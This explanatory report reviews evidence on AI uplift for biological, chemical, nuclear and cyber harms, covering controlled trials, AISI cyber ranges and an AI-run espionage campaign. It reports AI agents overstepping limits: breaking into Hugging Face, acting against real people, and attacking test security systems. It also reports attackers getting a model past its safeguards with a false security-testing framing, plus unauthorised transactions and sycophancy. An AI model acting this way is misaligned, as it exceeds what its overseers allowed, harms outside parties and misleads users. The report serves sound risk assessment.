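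Cyber did better than biology, but mainly in attention and authority. Executive Order 14409 gave named agencies tasks and deadlines but no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the new clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The government's testing centre, renamed again and now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The shortage of money for testing therefore affects the whole subject, including cyber, despite the president's attention to it.

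Officials seem to have become more interested in biology again. The Philadelphia Inquirer article mentions a recent series of briefings between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies, and a new initiative that involves the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI also wants to give officials Rosalind, a special version of GPT for biological defence. The White House has so few specialists of its own that it depends partly on the developers to tell it how dangerous their models are.

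## How strong is the evidence on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons?

When the White House put biological weapons first in July 2023, nobody had published a controlled study of whether language models helped people make them. A controlled study compares people who have a model with similar people who don't, so it directly measures how much the model helps. The closest thing was a classroom exercise that year in which chatbots gave non-scientists relevant dual-use information. It involved about three groups and had no comparison group without a chatbot, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reviews earlier trials and presents a large one conducted at Amazon.

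Researchers have since run about ten controlled trials, nearly all of them on biology. The results differ, partly because some trials measured knowledge, others written plans and others laboratory work.

### RAND's planning exercise

The RAND Corporation ran one of the first such studies in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 12 teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack.

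Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations therefore gets 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. RAND chose this measure because an attack needs both parts to work.

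Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was detailed and accurate enough for an effective attack.

The exercise was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect one of 0.22. Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than which tools it had. The best plan, which scored 5.24, came from an extra team skilled at getting round safeguards but with no background in biology or operations. RAND attributed the plan's success to diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the model. However, only four experts scored this plan, and they skipped the formal discussion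 that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Two other extra teams, who knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last even though they had a model.

Safeguards also affected the result, because one of the models refused many detailed questions and its teams went back to searching the web. Developers usually test a model without safeguards in a dangerous-capability evaluation, but RAND did not. The exercise therefore shows how useful two 2023 models were with their refusals in place, and they might have been more useful without them.

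RAND announced in January 2024 that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the announcement might overstate the results, because the exercise had tested only whether people could write a plan. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, writing that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk".

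Rocco Casagrande, whose firm worked on the exercise, had described the findings differently to the Senate a month earlier, in December 2023. He wrote that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, though he called the finding preliminary. In the published figures, teams with a model scored 0.31 points higher on operations, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Even with the better of the two models, the gap was 0.88 points (p = 0.14). The published scores agree with his other finding, that there was no significant difference on the scientific side.

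Neither document explains the discrepancy. Casagrande may have seen scores from before the experts finished their discussions, or he may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense. Either way, senators heard about a benefit that the published report did not confirm.

### OpenAI's trial, and the position in 2023

OpenAI reported a larger biology trial in 2024. According to the review by Gupta and colleagues, it involved 50 experts and 50 students and compared using GPT-4 and the web with using the web alone. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

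The correction is necessary because a study that measures many things will find some differences by luck. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But correcting for this also makes a small real effect easier to miss. The same review lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic, in which 30 experts worked on a mix of CBRN subjects with versions of Claude 3. That trial also found no significant uplift.

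These results came too late to inform the choice of categories. RAND's teams were still questioning the models on 22 September 2023, two months after the White House commitments, and RAND published the scores three months after Biden signed his executive order. For biology, officials had Gryphon's red-teaming and forecasts such as Amodei's. For chemical weapons, they had Urbina's experiment. For radiological and nuclear weapons, they had little beyond the specialists' questioning of GPT-4.

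That was a reasonable basis for testing models, especially in biology, where an attack could be so severe, but it was not good evidence that a model already gave an attacker a real advantage. The first trials found no clear sign of such an advantage, but they did not refute Amodei's forecast, which was about the models of 2025 and 2026.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

By 2025 models were doing very well on written tests. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced that year, which is the source of the virology questions OpenAI later used for Astra. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. The experts could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or a language model.

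Anthropic also ran trials in which novices planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon, with only eight to ten people in each group. Gupta and colleagues summarize the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues write that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

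This trial is weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. Gupta and colleagues list only descriptive ratios for it, with no significance test, and one unusually able person can change the average in a group of eight a good deal. But the ASL-3 decision was a precaution, not a finding that the model could help someone build a weapon, so even a small trial that suggested a benefit was a reason for more protection.

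Laboratory evidence was scarcer. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers began assessing in July 2024 how well GPT-4o could help people with standard experimental tasks. Gupta and colleagues list two small laboratory trials from 2025. Anthropic's had eight participants and showed no evidence of uplift. The other had ten, and the group with AI appeared to do better, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

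### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. CSIS cites this trial for its finding of no significant effect. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

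Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together stood in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

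Four people with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without one (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether having a model helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It found no significant difference, but this does not show that access to a model had no effect.

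People with a model did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without a model (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

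The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance, which would have made it hard for anyone to choose a more convenient measure afterwards.

### Why tests, plans and laboratory work disagree

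The expert who writes a test question has already solved part of the problem by noticing what went wrong in an experiment, describing it in technical terms and leaving out irrelevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to do all of this before a model can help, and then has to recognise a bad answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with a model submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without one, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

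Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups, with and without a model, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with a model became less convinced that it was helping, while people without one became more convinced that it would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve entirely at a computer, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison, novices with models outperformed the experts. The trial's weaknesses include that participants knew which group they were in and that a few found questions from two of the public tests online. But the effect was large, and it fits the other study CSIS cites, on writing virus protocols.

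Even on computer tasks, models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so testing a model by itself can overstate what a novice would achieve with it. If models learn to do more of the work themselves, the user's limits will matter less for computer tasks, but a person or machine will still have to do the laboratory work.

Substantial help at one stage of a long process can also be hard to detect in the final results. Suppose a project has three stages and a novice has a 40% chance of passing each. The chance of finishing is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 50%, the chance of finishing becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%. A trial that counted only finished projects would need thousands of participants to detect that difference.

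Laboratory trials also leave out parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention and connect all the steps. Models might help more with this planning than with handling cells, or the extra obstacles might stop the attacker even with a model's help. Planning trials cover some of these stages, but the judges have to guess whether a plan would work.

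### What has changed since mid-2025

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The published laboratory trials all used models from 2025 or earlier. Astra scored two and a half times the human experts' average on the virology questions, which shows that written knowledge is no longer the main limit. Users may also have become better at getting help from models. Participants in the trial had only four hours of training, and 40% of those given a model never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. Some newer tools specialise in biological data and laboratory protocols, and others automate some of the physical work.

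The trials also provide little evidence about people who already have some training. Researchers recruit novices because most safety frameworks focus on them. But a trained biologist can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, and so might gain more from the same model. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns teams of specialists, and none of these trials tested such teams.

Repeating the Cambridge trial with current models would help, but the new trial would have to be larger or give people more time. By a standard calculation, it would need about 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, if the success rate without a model stayed at 6.6%.

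People have also drawn on weaker evidence. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports conversations that Kevin Esvelt had with several leading chatbots. The chatbots' answers included advice on spreading pathogens, and Esvelt considered some answers too dangerous to share. The conversations show that the safeguards did not block everything. But the answers were not compared with what a search engine would find, and Esvelt, a genetic engineer, could tell a good answer from a bad one.

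Surveys of experts measure what researchers believe, and the trials provide little evidence for checking those beliefs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 researchers estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% from AI's dangerous capabilities and 12% from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) notes that experts still hotly debate how serious the danger is.

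The evidence that models can greatly improve a novice's answers and written protocols in biology is much stronger than it was in 2023. The evidence on laboratory work suggests that the models of mid-2025 provide a modest benefit at most, with a wide margin of error. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, still counts laboratories, trained people, specialised equipment and experimental checks among the barriers to misuse. Safeguards are reasonable given this much uncertainty, but nobody has publicly shown that a current model would get a novice past those barriers.

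### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is far less public evidence on the rest of CBRN. The main exception is a 2026 trial by Gupta and colleagues, mostly Amazon staff working with specialists from the research firm Nemesys Insights. They collected attack plans from 527 participants across all four fields. Some participants planned from the start with a model that Amazon had not yet released, some planned without it, and some wrote a plan alone and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

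An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. The table shows the results alongside the historical record that Gupta and colleagues used to judge how realistic the plans were.

| Field | Past plots by non-state actors | Cases where the model's guidance reached expert level | Material uplift |
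|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 plots; 214 led to use; 11 caused at least 100 casualties | 69% | No |
| Biological | 89 plots; 23 led to use; none caused 100 casualties | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 42 plots; 3 led to use; none caused 100 casualties | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 23 thefts or insider transfers of material; authorities recovered it in 19 | 26% | No |

Uplift was smallest in biology, which every developer tests, and largest for radiological weapons, which OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped from their thresholds. Amazon then trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a second round of tests.

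This is one trial of one model, and nobody carried out the plans. The radiological result is also less clear than it looks in the table. Gupta and colleagues report that it met their rule, but the significant gains they describe were in plans written from scratch, and elsewhere they call the result only "slightly above" the threshold. The biological scenario was an attack on a public event meant to infect at least 100 people, not a pandemic. Developers' main concern is a disease that could spread much further, so the trial does not show that they are wrong to worry most about biology.

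It does show that a result in one field is a poor guide to another. This supports an objection that Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, raised in "The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap" (*TIME*, February 2026). They argue that AI security work concentrates too heavily on a lone terrorist with a virus. Pandemic viruses, they write, "are not an adequate proxy for other threats", because chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread between people involve different technical steps. They want separate tests for each, and more attention to states and terrorist groups.

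The objection applies directly to OpenAI's practice of judging chemical risk by biology tests. The greater severity of a biological attack is a good reason to test biology first, but it does not make a model's virology score a good measure of how much the model could help with chemistry. The historical record also supports Hersman and Nelson, since chemical plots have been more common and have led to more of the large attacks.

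Some of their other claims are harder to check. They suggest that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, but give no example. They also think a lack of classified data is part of the reason developers have retreated from safety commitments, though secrecy was only one of the reasons OpenAI gave for downgrading nuclear weapons.

The public evidence on chemical weapons now consists mainly of Amazon's trial, Urbina's experiment with design software, and tests of knowledge such as DualChem. None of them shows that a chatbot has helped a novice make a chemical weapon. There is little public evidence on radiological weapons beyond Amazon's trial, so the one positive result still needs an independent check.

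The evidence on nuclear weapons is even thinner. Participants in Amazon's trial played a smuggler who had to acquire material and move it across a border. They did not have to design or build a weapon, so the trial did not test whether a model can help with that. The most relevant tests are probably the National Nuclear Security Administration's classified ones with Anthropic. The government has not said how much other classified testing it has done on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

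## How strong is the evidence on cyberattacks?

Testers can study cyberattacks more directly than CBRN weapons, because they can let a model attack a computer and see whether it gets in. In 2023, these tests gave little cause for alarm. OpenAI found GPT-4's hacking abilities "not vastly superior" to those of earlier models, though it thought they could lower the cost of some steps in an attack.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran an experiment in June 2023, a month before the White House commitments. People with different amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games, using either ChatGPT or search engines and other existing resources. The results and a review of published research suggested that both skilled and unskilled attackers might benefit, most of all in social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). The best evidence of the time therefore pointed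 mainly to social engineering, but the White House asked companies to test whether models could help find and exploit software flaws.

### Longer tasks and simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, making the tests harder as models improved. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. By then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

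AISI measures the pace of change with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by this factor in a year:

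yearly growth = 2^(12/d)

The first estimate therefore implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the second by a factor of about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

The exact figures are uncertain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI relied on estimates of human times for more than half of the full set. It also limited how much text a model could process on each task, because the newest models otherwise succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate software engineering tests. These results make it fairly safe to say that the horizon has been doubling in months rather than years.

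These tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real attack takes many steps in sequence. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The first range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| Range | What the model faces | Results |
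|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | April 2026: Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts. May 2026: a newer version finished 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial equipment, also undefended | April 2026: Mythos Preview never finished. May 2026: the newer version finished 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with automated protection | December 2026: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

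The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved. AISI warned in April that nobody was defending these networks and that setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

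Zero Energy partly addressed that problem. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI gave it stronger security and did not plant a route for attackers to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range took five months to prepare. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. That was presumably one of its faster runs, because Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

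Several conditions made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the protections in Windows, and no people were watching for intruders. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve them. That seems right about the models' problem-solving, but the test provides little evidence of whether they could stay hidden from a good security team. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, raised the same reservation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

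### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI gave Astra its Critical cyber rating three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. It had first written in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that level, and then gathered more evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that some of this material might have been in the model's training data, so it made a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate test, it combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These findings, along with the attack on a browser, support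 the rating more strongly than the perfect score does, because Astra couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI was judging its own model, but the Zero Energy result gives the rating some outside support. AISI gave the models only a hardened target and an objective, which is close to one of the two criteria for Critical. The support is limited because Zero Energy is a single small network and Astra had failed the hardest challenges set by the security firm Irregular.

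By contrast, OpenAI's "High" rating in biology is still a precaution. Its cyber testers could settle a question within a month, but answering the equivalent question about a virus would take a long laboratory study.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of attackers using a model at scale. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got the model to help by falsely presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

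CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by describing breaches of at least 30 organisations. That overstates what Anthropic found, since the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and only a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. The attackers used mostly standard, freely available security tools. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

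The estimate leaves out much of what made the attack possible. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. So the model probably saved skilled attackers a lot of work, but the case doesn't show that a novice could have done the same.

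Outsiders could check very little of this. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators normally publish technical traces of an attack so other organisations can check whether they were victims too. Anthropic published none, although Klein said it had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf".

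Beaumont's point counts against any claim that Claude invented new ways to attack. It matters less for assessing risk, because an attacker who can use ordinary techniques on many targets at once does not need new ones. Easterly's objection is harder to answer because Anthropic provided no comparison with other tools.

Reports of more recent cases give even less detail. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not report how much AI contributed to them.

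### From test scores to real attacks

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who work at Cisco, argue that researchers too often treat a high test score as evidence of danger. They point out that a risk assessment has three parts: what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A test of a model's skill covers only the first and some of the second. Attackers will adopt a capable tool if it also cuts their costs, reaches more victims, requires less expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who they are and whether the tool makes new attacks possible or brings in new attackers.

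Their main example is phishing, the cyber skill for which GPT-4 had the best results in 2023. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing that year, even though ChatGPT, which seems ideal for writing fraudulent emails, had come out in November 2022. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If scammers mainly needed cheap web addresses, help with writing would have made little difference.

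This is good evidence that a skill can exist without producing a wave of attacks, though it doesn't rule out every effect. Counts of phishing reports would not show an improvement in quality if scammers sent the same number of emails but deceived more people.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested how well three models of the time could assist a hacker. They wrote 100 technical questions in the neutral language a system administrator might use. The models answered at least 90% of them but were right only 33–55% of the time, depending on the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because such help sped up known techniques but didn't let a complete novice carry out an attack. They expected to worry more if anyone could download a much more accurate model without safeguards, or if tools that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack became freely available.

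Later evidence has made part of their objection implausible, namely that models are too unreliable or too expensive to interest serious attackers. The espionage campaign shows that a capable group adopted a frontier model, and Klein's estimate suggests that the model saved the group a lot of labour. The Zero Energy runs show that an attack on a hardened network can cost a few hundred dollars in computing, at least in a simulation.

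The rest of the objection still stands. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker, so this evidence includes no cyber equivalent of the large controlled trials in biology. The espionage campaign was eventually detected. Criminals could not simply buy the models that AISI tested, because the public versions have safeguards. The harm in these accounts is also far below the scale that OpenAI requires for a headline category.

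Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the counterargument that nobody can reliably predict which skills attackers will adopt, so broad testing is a useful early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and still need to set priorities. AISI's series of tests supports the case for early warning, because it recorded progress from beginner to expert tasks before models could finish The Last Ones. This gave defenders some notice, although they could not tell from the scores how much damage would follow.

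### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills to repair software. In 2024 an AI agent from Google's Big Sleep project found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite this as an early example of what such systems could do. After Astra found two flaws in V8, OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers. Anthropic also used Claude to analyse the large amounts of data from its investigation of the espionage campaign.

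That last example is part of Anthropic's argument for continuing to release such models. The company reasons that if attackers will have AI anyway, defenders need it too. The argument has some force, but Anthropic sells the product it recommends, and the attackers in this case used Anthropic's own AI.

Defenders also have more to do than attackers after finding a flaw, because the discovery protects nobody until the maker writes a fix and users install it. Haigh advised organisations to address flaws within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot update or monitor. He conceded that none of his advice was new. For an organisation that takes weeks to install an update, faster discovery could make things worse, at least for a while.

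Safeguards can also slow defenders down. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda stated a malicious purpose openly, the models still complied with 64–81% of requests, compared with at least 90% for the neutral versions. A stricter model would refuse more attackers, but also more administrators asking the same question. OpenAI accepted that drawback for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. It planned to give more defenders access to the advanced abilities later.

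The balance between attack and defence is therefore uncertain. AISI reports that defenders have become significantly better at finding flaws, but this does not show how many attacks they have prevented.

### Intrusions that nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test called ExploitGym. AISI reported an incident of its own in August. It had given agents internet access during a cyber test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took "sustained action against real people", according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI adds that several other organisations had incidents in which agents did things their operators had not intended.

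AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. By October it was able to resume most of its testing.

In 2023, the cyber category mainly covered people misusing models. OpenAI and the White House both listed autonomous behavior by models separately, although the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 for such behavior included carrying out a phishing attack and hiding its traces on a server. The idea of a model hacking on its own was therefore familiar, but the 2023 lists did not describe an agent breaking into an outside company while taking a test.

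The testing itself contributed to the danger, because dangerous-capability evaluations usually run without full safeguards. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI now plans for two causes of severe cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. On 18 August it described the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's abilities as separate developments, and Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. When tested without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated test, and OpenAI later held back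 GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits.

### Was cyber the right category for the reason given?

In 2023 Amodei told the Senate he suspected that misuse like that in biology might be possible in cyber as well, and the White House treated hacking as a national-security threat. About two years later, a state-sponsored group used a frontier model against companies and governments, which supports their view of the kind of misuse to expect. However, Anthropic described the theft of information, so events have not yet supported the larger fear of destruction on a national scale.

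Amodei had better test results for biology than for cyber, but the prediction about cyber has so far come closer to being fulfilled. One likely reason is that customers want models that write and repair software, and Anthropic notes that coding skill is useful for cyberattacks. Developers were therefore going to improve their models' hacking abilities whether or not they meant to, while there was no comparable market for chatbots that could handle cells in a laboratory. This commercial demand would have been a stronger argument for listing cyber in 2023 than the comparison with biology.

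The cyberattack category also turned out to be useful beyond preventing misuse. A model that can't hack can't help a malicious customer do so or break into another company on its own initiative, so a threshold based on ability covers both dangers. Refusals and account bans work against malicious customers, but they give little protection when a developer tells its own agent to hack as part of a test. Those tests need secure isolation and close monitoring.

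## Which harms did the focus leave out, and does that count against it?

In July 2023 the White House asked companies to test for "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". It put them last on its list, and most later American lists dropped them. Developers still test for many of these harms, but they rarely say in advance what they will do about a bad result.

### Bias, fraud, emotional harm and manipulation

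Developers now publish less about bias than they used to. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports released by developers with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

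Developers' average score for reporting on bias, weighted by the number of models released each quarter, fell from about 0.87 in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first nine months of 2025. A changing mix of companies could explain part of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. The score for all developers recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out that quarter. These figures measure what companies publish, so a company that tests for bias privately gets no credit.

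Developers test for fraud mainly by asking a model to help with it. For Astra, OpenAI used conversations in which the model could act through connected services, and checked its actions as well as its final answer. OpenAI reports that Astra handled requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests for a related problem, payments the customer never approved. In deliberately tricky office tasks with the default confirmation rules, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

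Tests for emotional harm have become more elaborate. OpenAI simulates long conversations with a distressed user who responds to what the model writes, and counts every reply that breaks the company's rules, not only the last one. It separately tests how models respond to users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six.

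Of the four developers compared earlier, only Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. None of the four has published a threshold for holding back a model over bias, fraud or emotional harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the company treating biological risk more cautiously than hate speech. OpenAI applied its "High" biology safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, as it had with ChatGPT agent. The faster GPT-5 model, which answers most questions, did significantly worse than GPT-4o in a test of threatening hate speech. OpenAI noted that another of its models had scored similarly, released the faster model and promised improvements.

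A company can withdraw a model over a harm for which it has set no threshold. By May 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn a new version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it only after people had started using it, then developed a sycophancy score and used it in training GPT-5.

### Conversations about suicide

The best figures on harm among real users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The company estimated how many people showed signs of each of three problems in a given week, and compared an updated GPT-5 with the previous version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each problem.

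| Sign of a problem | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable answers, previous GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 77% | 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

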